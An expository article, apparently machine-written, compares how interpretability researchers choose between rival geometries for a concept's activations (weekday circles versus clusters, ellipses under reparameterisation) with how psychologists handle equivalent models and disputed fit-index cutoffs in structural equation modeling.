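# Choosing Between Rival Geometries for a Concept's Representation When Several Fit a Network Equally Well

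## Shapes in activation space and how they are tested

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these lists, including geometric ones. If each list is treated as a point in space, the points for one concept (the days of the week, the integers, the years of a century) often form a recognizable shape such as a line or a circle. Researchers treat the shape as a hypothesis about how the network stores the concept and what it could do with it. But several shapes often fit the same points, and several often pass the same experiments.

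The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Every position on the circle could stand for something, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. Or the network could have seven separate states arranged in a ring, with gaps that stand for nothing. A plot of the seven points looks the same in both cases. Engels and colleagues remarked that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, call the first reading the "continuous manifold assumption", and their experiments on three models favour the separate states.

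### Activations and centroids

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, which recurs in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token prompt yields 320 residual-stream activations, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

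A shape found at one layer and token position is evidence about that layer and position only, because a network can copy information from one position to another. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", for example, the information about Monday starts at the token "Monday", and Engels and colleagues found that Mistral and Llama copy it to the final token around layers 15 to 17.

A single activation also encodes much besides the day, so researchers average the activations of all inputs that share a value. This mean is called the value's centroid. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into 20 sentence templates and averaged the activations for each day, which gave seven centroids. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each sentence, but it can also be misleading. If half the activations for an ambiguous prompt lie near Monday and half near Tuesday, their mean falls between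 the two days, where there are no activations.

### The candidate geometries

A candidate geometry is a hypothesis about the shape that a concept's values form in activation space. For the simpler shapes, a formula gives the expected centroid x(v) of each value v. In the formulas below, a, b, c and d are vectors fitted to the data, and T is the period, which is seven for weekdays.

| Geometry | Expected centroids | What the hypothesis asserts |
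|---|---|---|
| Line | x(v) = a + v·b | Equal steps in the value are equal steps in one direction |
| Logarithmic line | x(v) = a + log(v)·b | One direction again, with steps that shrink as the value grows |
| Circle | x(v) = a + cos(2πv/T)·b + sin(2πv/T)·c | Values return to their starting point after T steps |
| Helix | x(v) = a + cos(2πv/T)·b + sin(2πv/T)·c + v·d | A circle that advances along a line |
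| Torus | Cosine and sine terms for two different periods | Each value has a position on two circles at once |
| Clusters | One free centroid per value | Space between the clusters stands for no value |
| Continuous manifold | Any smooth curve or surface | Points between the observed values stand for intermediate values |

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, fit shapes of this kind to representations of numbers, and add a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value. The fitted vectors can tilt, stretch or flatten a shape, so a "circle" in activation space may well be an ellipse. Some shapes include others as special cases. A helix with d set to zero is a circle, so the best-fitting helix is always at least as close to the data as the best-fitting circle, whatever shape the network uses.

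A ring of centroids is compatible with both clusters and a continuous manifold, which differ in what lies between the observed values. A smooth curve through the centroids cannot show which is right. Gupta and colleagues drew their curve with a periodic cubic spline, a flexible closed curve that passes through all seven centroids by construction, so everything between the centroids is interpolated.

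### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a concept's value from activations. The researcher collects activations with known labels, fits the probe to some of them and checks it on the rest. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues first projects each activation onto the five directions along which the activations vary most. It then applies a matrix that maps the activation for day number α as close as possible to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a unit circle.

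The researcher imposes the circle here by choosing the targets. Seven centroids in general position span six dimensions, so a linear map with an offset can send them to any seven points in a plane, including points on a circle with the days in calendar order or a shuffled one. The reduction to five dimensions removes some of this freedom. Even so, a successful circular probe mainly shows that the activations encode which day it is.

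Activation patching changes the network's state instead of reading it. A researcher might proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on "Two days from Friday is" and save the activation at the day token in some layer.
2. Run it on "Two days from Monday is", and at the same layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer has moved from Wednesday to Sunday.

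A patch can also replace only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then PPᵀ projects a vector onto it. The patched activation is h + PPᵀ(h′ − h), where h is the original activation and h′ is the donor's. In a variant, Engels and colleagues wrote the new day's point on an ideal circle into the two-dimensional subspace that their probe had found, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average.

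A successful patch shows that the change was enough to move the output in that setting. It can still mislead about the network's ordinary computation, because the patch may open a route that the unmodified network does not use, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates with a worked counterexample. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the donor's value may clash with its new context or a redundant circuit may supply the answer anyway, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

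Ablation removes information from a network's activations and measures how much its answers suffer. Kumar and colleagues replace the part of the activation h inside the subspace with its mean, which gives h − PPᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the mean activation, and count how many answers go wrong. If ablating the weekday subspace ruins calendar sums while ablating random subspaces of the same size does not, the network depends on something in the weekday subspace, but ablation cannot show what form it takes. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction*, such studies test whether a model uses a concept and leave open how it does so.

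Steering is the most tempting experiment for the weekday question because it can reach points between Monday and Tuesday, which ordinary patches with weekday prompts never do. The researcher moves an activation in small steps along a chosen direction or fitted curve and watches the output. But text might never produce those intermediate activations, and the network's response to them need not reflect how it normally works. Geiger and colleagues warn in *Causal Abstraction* that steering can reveal how to control a network without revealing how it reasons. Gupta and colleagues accordingly ask for evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect behaviour as intermediate values should before they call a shape continuous.

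### Searching for the right subspace

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which subspace of an activation to patch. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. DAS then rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable between two inputs, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent tunes the rotation so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

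A toy network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first neuron stood for the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should produce "true", but the sum is only 1.54 and the network still answers "false". If the rotation is undone before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, so the swap yields (1, 1) and the network answers "true". The hypothesis was correct, but the first swap failed because it used the wrong axes.

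The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain subspace holds the starting day and that later layers add the number of days. A researcher patches this subspace from "Four days from Friday is" into "Two days from Monday is". The patched run should add two days to Friday and answer Sunday, which differs from the correct answers to both prompts (Tuesday and Wednesday). If eight of ten such patches give the predicted day, the IIA is 0.8. A score of 1 for every variable means, in the words of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), that "all possible interventions produce the same effect" in the algorithm and the network.

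Such a score can't show whether the network represents weekdays as a dial or as seven separate states. Every patch in the example inserts a state that a real prompt produced, and every prompt names one of the seven days, so the two geometries predict the same answer for every patch. Both score 0.8, and both would score 1 if the network behaved perfectly.

### Four claims in one result

Reports of a shape tend to run several claims together. Kumar and colleagues separate four:

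- **Decodability:** a probe can read the concept from the activations.
- **Shape:** the concept's values form this figure rather than a rival one.
- **Ownership:** the figure belongs to this concept and not to a related one that the network also represents.
- **Causal use:** the network's output depends on the figure.

Ownership is the least familiar of these. Kumar and colleagues explain it with the product 23 × 17 = 391. Multiplying the units digits gives 3 × 7 = 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the last digit may therefore succeed by reading the 21, and any shape it finds may belong to the 21 rather than to the last digit. A perfect patching score doesn't rule out this confusion. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and reached an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether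 one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words and no separate record of the entailment.

Finding a shape in a network's activations also doesn't imply that the network uses it. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 weekday sums, about what guessing would give. When Kumar and colleagues tested all four claims on arithmetic, 46 of 1,330 cases passed every test.

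Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between kinds of evidence. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that it has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that it identifies *the* refusal mechanism.

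### Two ways of fitting equally well

Two hypotheses that fit the same data may be equivalent or nearly tied. Equivalent hypotheses make identical predictions about the kind of data collected, so no amount of that data can separate them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which a magnet can tell apart but repeated looking and weighing cannot. The dial and the seven states are equivalent in this way as long as the data consist of seven centroids, or of patches between prompts that each name a single day. More templates would locate the centroids more precisely but would not separate the two hypotheses. A discriminating test, meaning an observation or intervention for which the rivals predict different results, has to examine the gaps between the centroids.

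In a near tie, the models make different predictions but fit the available data almost equally well. Suppose a researcher has activations for the numbers 50 to 60 and wants to know whether their spacing is even or logarithmic. With the two ends held fixed, the predicted positions differ by at most about 2 percent of the line's length, which ordinary noise can hide. For the numbers 1 to 100, the largest difference is about 46 percent. More data, or a wider range of it, can break a near tie. Until then, a slightly better fit may reflect noise or the greater flexibility of one formula.

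Structural equation modeling is a branch of statistics that psychologists use to test equations linking measured variables to unmeasured ones. It is a useful comparison because its practitioners have faced both problems for decades. They have worked out which rival models no amount of their usual data can distinguish, and they have argued at length over how much a small difference in fit should count.

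## Equivalent models in structural equation modeling

Psychologists usually draw a structural equation model (SEM) as a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y. Survey data show how strongly two variables rise and fall together (their covariance), but not which influences the other, so researchers judge a model by whether its arrows would produce the covariances in the data. Sometimes quite different arrows produce exactly the same covariances, and then no survey, however large, can distinguish between the models.

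### From arrows to covariances

Suppose a survey records how much students exercise (X), how well they sleep (Y) and how they do in exams (Z). Rescale each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, so that covariances are the same as correlations. One theory is that exercise improves sleep and sleep improves marks, or X→Y→Z. If the correlation is 0.6 between exercise and sleep and 0.5 between sleep and marks, the equations are:

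- Y = 0.6X + e₁
- Z = 0.5Y + e₂

The residuals e₁ and e₂ stand for all other influences, and the model assumes that they are unrelated to X and to each other. Substituting for Y gives Z = 0.3X + 0.5e₁ + e₂. Since X has variance 1 and is unrelated to the residuals, its covariance with Z must be 0.30. The covariance is fixed at this value because the diagram has no direct arrow between exercise and marks.

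Larger models work the same way. If a matrix B holds the coefficients on the arrows and a matrix Ψ holds the variances and covariances of the residuals, the implied covariance matrix is Σ = (I − B)⁻¹Ψ(I − B)⁻ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Software adjusts the free entries of B and Ψ to bring Σ as close as possible to S, the covariance matrix of the sample. The usual method, maximum likelihood, minimises

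F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p,

where p is the number of variables. F is zero only if the model reproduces the sample exactly. The chi-square statistic is F multiplied by roughly the sample size, and fit indices, whose cutoffs are themselves in dispute, condense the mismatch in other ways.

Breckler (1990) explains in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* that a close fit supports a model only if the model has fewer free parameters than there are variances and covariances to reproduce. The survey supplies three variances and three covariances. The exercise model has five free parameters: two coefficients, the variance of X and two residual variances. It therefore has one degree of freedom (six minus five) and makes one testable prediction, that the correlation between exercise and marks is the product of the other two correlations.

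### Three diagrams with the same prediction

Other theories connect the same variables. Good marks may help students sleep, and rested students may exercise more (a reversed chain). Sleep may improve both exercise and marks (a fork). Or exercise and marks may be unrelated to each other but both improve sleep (a collider, so called because two arrows meet at Y). The table keeps the correlations at 0.6 and 0.5 throughout. Its last two columns give the result of an experiment that raises sleep quality by one unit.

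| Model | Diagram | Implied correlation of X and Z | Change in X if Y rises by 1 | Change in Z if Y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X→Y→Z | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed chain | X←Y←Z | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fork | X←Y→Z | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Collider | X→Y←Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A survey can distinguish the collider from the other three models, because the collider implies that exercise and marks are uncorrelated. If they correlate at 0.30, the collider is wrong. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork are equivalent models because they imply the same variances and covariances, whatever data the survey yields. But they make different predictions about what would happen if a university helped its students to sleep.

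Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, used the same four diagrams and found a general test for equivalence. Two diagrams without loops or hidden variables are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "uncoupled head-to-head nodes", places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. *Causality on Cross-Sectional Data* (2015) applies the theorem to SEMs. Of the four diagrams, only the collider has such a meeting point, so data can distinguish it from the others. Among students who sleep equally well, exercise and marks would correlate at about −0.43 under the collider and at zero under the other three models.

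The theorem also shows which arrow directions the data can support. If an arrow points the same way in every equivalent diagram, its direction affects the covariances the model implies. The researcher has assumed an arrow's direction, rather than inferred it from the data, if the arrow can be reversed without creating or removing a place where two unlinked variables both point to a third.

### Finding the rivals

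Researchers would like to list the equivalents of a model before they interpret it. Bentler and Satorra (2010), in *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence*, credit Stelzl with first pointing out, in 1986, that different causal hypotheses could have identical fit. Stelzl gave four rules for generating equivalent models without loops. In 1990 Lee and Hershberger simplified them to one replacing rule, which also covers some models with loops. It permits three kinds of change, under conditions on the surrounding arrows:

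- replacing an arrow with a correlation between the two variables' residuals;
- replacing a residual correlation with an arrow;
- reversing an arrow.

The simplest case is a pair of variables with the same causes. Once the model has accounted for those causes, each variable has a residual variance, and there is one residual covariance between them. An arrow in either direction or a residual correlation can reproduce that covariance.

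Applying replacement rules one arrow at a time can miss equivalent models, especially when unmeasured variables may connect the measured ones. *On the Semi-Markov Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) gives a counterexample to a rule that Pearl published for such cases. It also shows two equivalent models where no series of single-arrow changes of this kind turns one into the other. A researcher who finds no alternatives by swapping arrows therefore can't conclude that none exist.

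*Equivalent Models in Covariance Structure Analysis* (Luijben, 1991) considers two models, M1 and M2, that each expand the same restricted model, M0. Under some regularity conditions, M1 and M2 are equivalent near M0 exactly when the Jacobian for their combined free parameters is rank deficient. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how fast each implied covariance changes as each parameter changes, and it is rank deficient when some of its columns are linear combinations of others.

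A two-variable case shows why. Let M0 treat X and Y as unrelated, let M1 add an arrow X→Y with coefficient β, and let M2 add Y→X with coefficient γ. At M0, a small change in either coefficient alters only the covariance of X and Y, at a rate equal to the variance of X for β and the variance of Y for γ. The two columns of derivatives are therefore proportional, so near M0 the second arrow allows no change in the covariances that the first doesn't already allow. Luijben notes that, for any sample, the improvement in chi-square predicted from the analysis of M0 is then the same for M1, for M2 and for both additions together. *Linear Latent Variable Models* (2012) describes lava, a package for the statistical language R that runs a related check automatically. In its example, adding a correlation between the residuals of two outcomes is equivalent to adding an arrow to a third outcome.

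Bentler and Satorra's check needs nothing beyond ordinary SEM software. It takes two models, M1 and M2, where M1 has at least as many degrees of freedom:

1. Fit M1 to the sample and save the covariance matrix it implies.
2. Fit M2 to that implied matrix, as if it were data.
3. If the fit is perfect apart from rounding (F below 0.001, say), compare the degrees of freedom. Equal numbers mean that the models are equivalent, and a larger number for M1 means that M1 is nested in M2.
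4. If the fit is imperfect, the models are neither equivalent nor nested in this order.

Fitting the chain to the exercise survey gives a matrix with an entry of 0.30 for X and Z. The fork reproduces this matrix exactly and has the same degrees of freedom, so it passes. The collider requires that entry to be zero, and its best fit leaves F at about 0.09.

Two models can be equivalent even when neither fits the original data well. In one of Bentler and Satorra's examples, the sample covariance of two variables is 1.03, but the first model implies only 0.34. A second model reproduces the first model's implied matrix exactly, so it misfits the data in the same way. The check can also show nesting that isn't apparent from the diagrams. Bentler and Satorra found that one model was nested in another even though the arrow between two variables pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

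The method compares only the models that a researcher nominates, and its result holds only for data close to the sample. For example, one model might allow any covariance between X and Y, while another sets it equal to the square of a coefficient. The two fit equally well when the covariance is positive but not when it is negative.

### Published models and their unmentioned rivals

Breckler reviewed 72 applications of SEM in four journals of personality and social psychology from 1977 to 1987. Of these, 44 used cross-sectional data, collected at a single time, and only seven used experimental data. Breckler complained that reports rarely mentioned the potentially large number of models that would have fitted the data equally well.

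The most influential evidence comes from *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis* (MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues, 1993), which examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, but that researchers "almost universally ignored" them. Many equivalent models might be implausible, such as one in which exam results alter students' ages, so MacCallum and colleagues also studied three applications in detail. They found that equivalent models could offer substantively meaningful explanations of the same data.

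One of the three was a 1988 educational psychology model by Meece, Blumenfeld and Hoyle, which had three equivalents. Bentler and Satorra's equations show that in one of these, an arrow between two of the outcomes is reversed. The replacing rule allows this reversal because both outcomes have the same causes. The study's data could support the claim that the two outcomes were related, but not a claim about which influenced the other.

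By 2010 introductory textbooks covered equivalent models, but Bentler and Satorra wrote that researchers still tended to overlook them and that SEM programs did not help evaluate them. *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures* (Li and Singh, 2023) makes the same complaint about physics education, where some earlier studies had chosen conflicting directions for the same arrows without discussing the equivalent alternatives. Both papers report observations rather than new counts like the one from 1993, so they show that the omission persists but not how common it is now.

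Li and Singh surveyed 1,203 students in an introductory physics course about whether others saw them as a "physics person" (recognition), whether they believed they could do well in physics (self-efficacy), how interested they were in physics (interest), and whether they saw themselves as a physics person (identity). In their preferred model, recognition influences self-efficacy and interest, self-efficacy influences interest, and all three influence identity. Gender influences recognition, self-efficacy and interest. The model fits well by conventional standards.

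Twenty-six other models fit equally well. Each pair among recognition, self-efficacy and interest can have an arrow in either direction or only a covariance, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models with identical fit indices. The diagram omits only the direct arrow from gender to identity. Apart from checking how the survey questions group together, the fit therefore tests only the claim that gender affects identity through the other three variables. It doesn't test the arrows among those three, which are the ones that matter for teaching.

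If Li and Singh's preferred model is right, raising a student's self-efficacy by one standard deviation should raise interest by 0.27 standard deviations and identity by 0.25, and leave recognition unchanged. In an equivalent model where self-efficacy comes first, the same change should raise interest by 0.59, identity by 0.73, and recognition as well. Li and Singh favour their model because of interviews with 70 students, some of whom described how dismissive remarks from instructors had damaged their confidence and interest. This is a reasonable basis for preferring the model, and it is independent of fit.

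### Rotating factors

In factor analysis, the part of SEM that relates survey answers or test scores to unmeasured "factors", the data may not determine even what the factors are. A factor model writes the vector of scores as x = Λf + e, where f contains the factors, Λ contains the loadings (how strongly each score depends on each factor), and e is the error. For any invertible matrix T, Λf equals (ΛT)(T⁻¹f), so replacing Λ with ΛT and f with T⁻¹f leaves every predicted score unchanged.

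A model might have two uncorrelated factors, verbal and numerical ability. A vocabulary test loads 0.8 on the verbal factor and 0.2 on the numerical one, and an arithmetic test loads 0.2 and 0.8. The implied covariance between the tests is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, on which vocabulary loads 0.71 and 0.42 and arithmetic loads 0.71 and −0.42. The implied covariance is still 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The new factors look like general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers. A psychologist cannot determine from test scores whether the mind contains verbal and numerical ability or general ability and a leaning without adding an assumption, such as that certain loadings are zero.

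### The same freedom in a network's last layer

Neural networks have a closely related freedom at their output. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its last activation, h, with an output vector w that belongs to the token. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. Multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ. The new logit is

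(Ah)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀw) = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = hᵀw,

which is the old one. The network gives the same probabilities for every input, but its activations form a different shape.

Let A be diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Its inverse transpose halves the first coordinate. Suppose the centroids of the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A centroid at 60 degrees is (0.50, 0.87), and its inner product with an output vector at 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.50), is 0.87. Applying A to the centroid gives (1.00, 0.87), and applying the inverse transpose to the output vector gives (0.43, 0.50). Their inner product is still 0.87, but the circle has become an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. Neighbouring days, which were all 0.87 apart, are now between 0.90 and 1.73 apart.

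Most transformers multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before computing the logits. If the network doesn't also use its output vectors to encode its input, doubling one factor and halving the matching entry of every output vector produces a second network with the same logits but a different geometry.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if two such networks give identical probabilities, their last-layer vectors h and h′ can differ only by an invertible matrix, under a "diversity condition". Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the proof subtracts one token's output vector from all the others. It then takes enough tokens for the resulting vectors to span the space, and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix L for one network and L′ for the other. Equal probabilities require Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′ for every input,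 which gives h = Ah′ with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. The diversity condition guarantees that the tokens and inputs vary enough for these matrices to be invertible. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) derives a similar result that also allows the vectors to shift by a constant.

An invertible matrix keeps straight lines straight and closed loops closed, and it preserves the dimension of a subspace, but it can change lengths and angles. So if the weekdays lie in a plane, the network's outputs are compatible with a circle or an ellipse but not with a straight line. Conclusions based on distances between days, or on the angle between two concepts, are less reliable. Conclusions about shape are also weaker when seven centroids spread over six dimensions, because a projection to a plane can then put them in almost any arrangement.

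*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises a different way to measure lengths and angles, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their "causal inner product" makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. In its concrete version, the squared length of an activation h is hᵀCh, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary consists of the seven days of the week, with output vectors evenly spaced on the unit circle. Then C is diag(1/2, 1/2), and every centroid has squared length 1/2. After the transformation, C becomes diag(1/8, 1/2), and a centroid at angle θ has squared length (2 cos θ)²/8 + (sin θ)²/2, which is still 1/2, so the ellipse is a circle by this measure.

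This makes the measurement consistent but doesn't show that the circle is meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites an objection by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by a covariance matrix can itself make them so.

Yao and colleagues also show that this freedom differs between parts of the network. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their inner product. Transforming the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the residual stream and its angles unchanged, but it affects the angles between keys. One of their examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. It can discard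 different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

### What separates the models

In the exercise survey, an experiment on sleep would separate all four diagrams, as the table's last columns show. A new variable could also help. Suppose living near a gym correlates at 0.4 with exercise and affects sleep only through exercise. If exercise improves sleep, living near a gym should correlate with sleep at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If sleep drives exercise, the correlation should be zero. Time order rules out arrows from later events to earlier ones, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause. Verma and Pearl note that when the data seem to require an arrow backwards in time, an unmeasured common cause can replace it.

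Such evidence is hard for survey researchers to get. To test their preferred arrows, Li and Singh suggest having instructors write encouraging comments on homework in one class but not in another, and comparing surveys from the start and end of the course. The comments would have to change recognition without directly changing self-efficacy or interest, which is hard to arrange with people.

Network researchers have much better access to what they study than survey researchers do. They can record activations directly instead of inferring them from questionnaires. They can replace one subspace of one activation, restore the network and repeat the experiment thousands of times. They can also write inputs that no existing text contains and retrain the network from a different random start. A network researcher could often collect in an afternoon the kind of data that a survey researcher lacks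 when choosing between a chain and a fork. Even so, several explanations can still fit the results of interventions.

This advantage does not help in choosing between the circle and the ellipse, for a different reason. The chain and the fork are rival claims about students, and at most one is right. A network with the circle and a network with the ellipse are both possible, and anyone who records the activations can see which one is present. The outputs do not show whether the roundness matters. Swapping complete activations between prompts has the same effect in both networks, and a linear probe can read both equally well once its weights are adjusted. A steering vector of fixed length along the stretched axis moves the logits only half as far in the ellipse network, but this difference disappears if the researcher stretches the vector along with the activations.

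Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's geometry is a fact about that network, even if other weights could have done the same job. They add that anyone who wants to attribute the geometry to more than a single training run has to show that it recurs across random starts and training runs. For someone who wants to monitor or steer one deployed model, that model's geometry may be enough.

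Retraining can also make a network with the circle behave differently from one with the ellipse. Suppose a training step updates only the output vectors, to raise the logit of the correct token. The step adds a multiple of the activation h to that token's output vector, which raises the logit in proportion to the squared length of h. On the circle, the squared length is 1 for every weekday. On the ellipse, it is 4 for a day at the end of the long axis and 1 for a day at the end of the short axis, so two networks that agreed on every input would disagree after one step.

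## Disputes over fit indices and their cutoffs

Researchers can't use fit to choose between equivalent models. Most models also fit imperfectly, so researchers must decide how much misfit to tolerate. Psychologists adopted a few standard cutoffs after 1999 and have argued about them ever since. Interpretability researchers face a similar decision when a probe is right 94 percent of the time, or when a circle accounts for most of the variation among centroids.

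### Four measures of misfit

Suppose a questionnaire has 11 questions and a researcher proposes a model with 26 free parameters. The questions give 11 variances and 55 covariances, so the model has 66 − 26 = 40 degrees of freedom (df). In the formulas below, N is the number of people, p is the number of variables, and F is the minimised discrepancy between the model and the sample. T₀ and df₀ are the values of T and df for a "null model" in which no two variables correlate, and r is the difference between an observed and an implied entry of the covariance matrix, in correlation units. Negative values of T − df count as zero.

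| Measure | Formula | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | T = (N − 1)F | Lower |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | √[(T − df) / (df(N − 1))] | Lower |
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | 1 − (T − df) / (T₀ − df₀) | Higher |
| Standardized root mean residual (SRMR) | √[sum of r² / (p(p + 1)/2)] | Lower |

Researchers use the chi-square test to check whether the model could be exactly right. If it is, and the answers follow a normal distribution, T averages 40 and exceeds 55.8 in 5 percent of samples, so a researcher testing at the 5 percent level rejects the model when T is above that value.

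Now suppose the model is slightly wrong, with a discrepancy of 0.15 that would remain no matter how many people answered. T then averages about 40 + 0.15(N − 1). With 101 people that is 55, and the test does not reject the model. With 301 people it is 85, and the test rejects the model decisively, although it is no more wrong than before. According to the psychologist David Kenny, the test almost always rejects a model once there are 400 or more cases.

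RMSEA removes this dependence on sample size. It subtracts the 40 points expected from chance alone, divides the rest by the degrees of freedom times the sample size, and takes the square root. Before the square root, the first sample gives 15/(40 × 100) and the second gives 45/(40 × 300). Both equal 0.00375, so RMSEA is 0.061 in both samples.

CFI measures how much better the model fits than the null model. If T₀ is 355 in the smaller sample, with 55 degrees of freedom, CFI is 1 − 15/300 = 0.95. If the questions correlate more weakly and T₀ is only 205, CFI drops to 0.90, even though the model's own chi-square is the same. *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?*, an essay for researchers in life sciences education, reports the objection that the null model is an unrealistically extreme comparison. Hardly anyone believes that 11 related survey questions are uncorrelated,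 so fitting much better than the null model may be a small achievement.

SRMR is roughly the typical size of the errors in the correlations. Because it is an average, it can be low even when one error is large, if the others are small. If the model gets one of the 55 correlations wrong by 0.30 and everything else right, SRMR is √(0.09/66), or 0.037, which most researchers would consider good.

### Where the cutoffs came from

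Hu and Bentler published the most widely used cutoffs in 1999. They recommended a CFI close to 0.95 or above, an RMSEA close to 0.06 or below and an SRMR close to 0.08 or below. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, explain how such values come out of a simulation:

1. The researcher writes down a "population model", which is true by definition, and draws many random samples from it.
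2. The researcher fits a correct model and a deliberately wrong one to the samples, and records the fit indices.
3. The researcher looks for a cutoff that accepts most of the correct models and rejects most of the wrong ones.

Hu and Bentler simulated only models with three factors and 15 items. They varied the distributions and the sample size, and introduced errors into either the loadings or the covariances between factors. They warned against applying the results too widely. Groskurth and colleagues report that applied researchers mostly ignored the warning, even though fit indices also depend on the size of the loadings, the estimation method, the sample size and the distribution of the answers.

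*In search of golden rules* (Marsh, Hau and Wen, 2004) found that many of the deliberately wrong models in the simulations fitted well enough to pass Hu and Bentler's own cutoffs. The chance of rejecting such models also fell as the samples grew, whereas a statistical test normally gets better at detecting errors with more data.

Suppose, for example, that the model with 40 degrees of freedom is wrong by an amount that corresponds to an RMSEA of 0.05 in an unlimited sample. With 101 people, the estimate varies so much that about a third of samples give a value above 0.06. With 1,001 people, the estimates are closer to 0.05, and only about 3 percent of samples exceed 0.06. If an RMSEA of 0.05 is acceptable, the cutoff is behaving consistently, but the model should not have been counted among those it ought to reject.

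Marsh and colleagues also found that every index worked better for detecting differences in error between nested models than for judging one model in isolation. Yuan (2005) raised a more basic doubt about whether cutoffs such as 0.05 and 0.95 had any connection to the distributions of the indices.

### The proposal to abandon the indices

In a 2007 article in *Personality and Individual Differences*, Barrett proposed that researchers abandon approximate fit indices, such as RMSEA, CFI and SRMR, and take a significant chi-square seriously. *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?* quotes Barrett's suspicion that social scientists could not face the possibility that "most of their models do not fit their data" and had invented indices to avoid it. The essay also criticizes researchers for describing borderline values as "good", "adequate" or "marginal" according to personal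 opinion.

Steiger (2007) replied in the same journal with *Understanding the limitations of global fit assessment in structural equation modeling*, which agreed that using global indices to justify weak models was an important issue but criticised the proposed ban. Another reply, *On tests and indices for evaluating structural models* (Bentler, 2007), made eight recommendations for better reporting that differed substantially from Barrett's. The worked example shows why many researchers wanted an alternative to the chi-square test, because the test rejected the model in one survey but not in the other only because the first had 200 more respondents. If every theory is at least slightly wrong, the test will reject even the useful ones when the survey is large enough.

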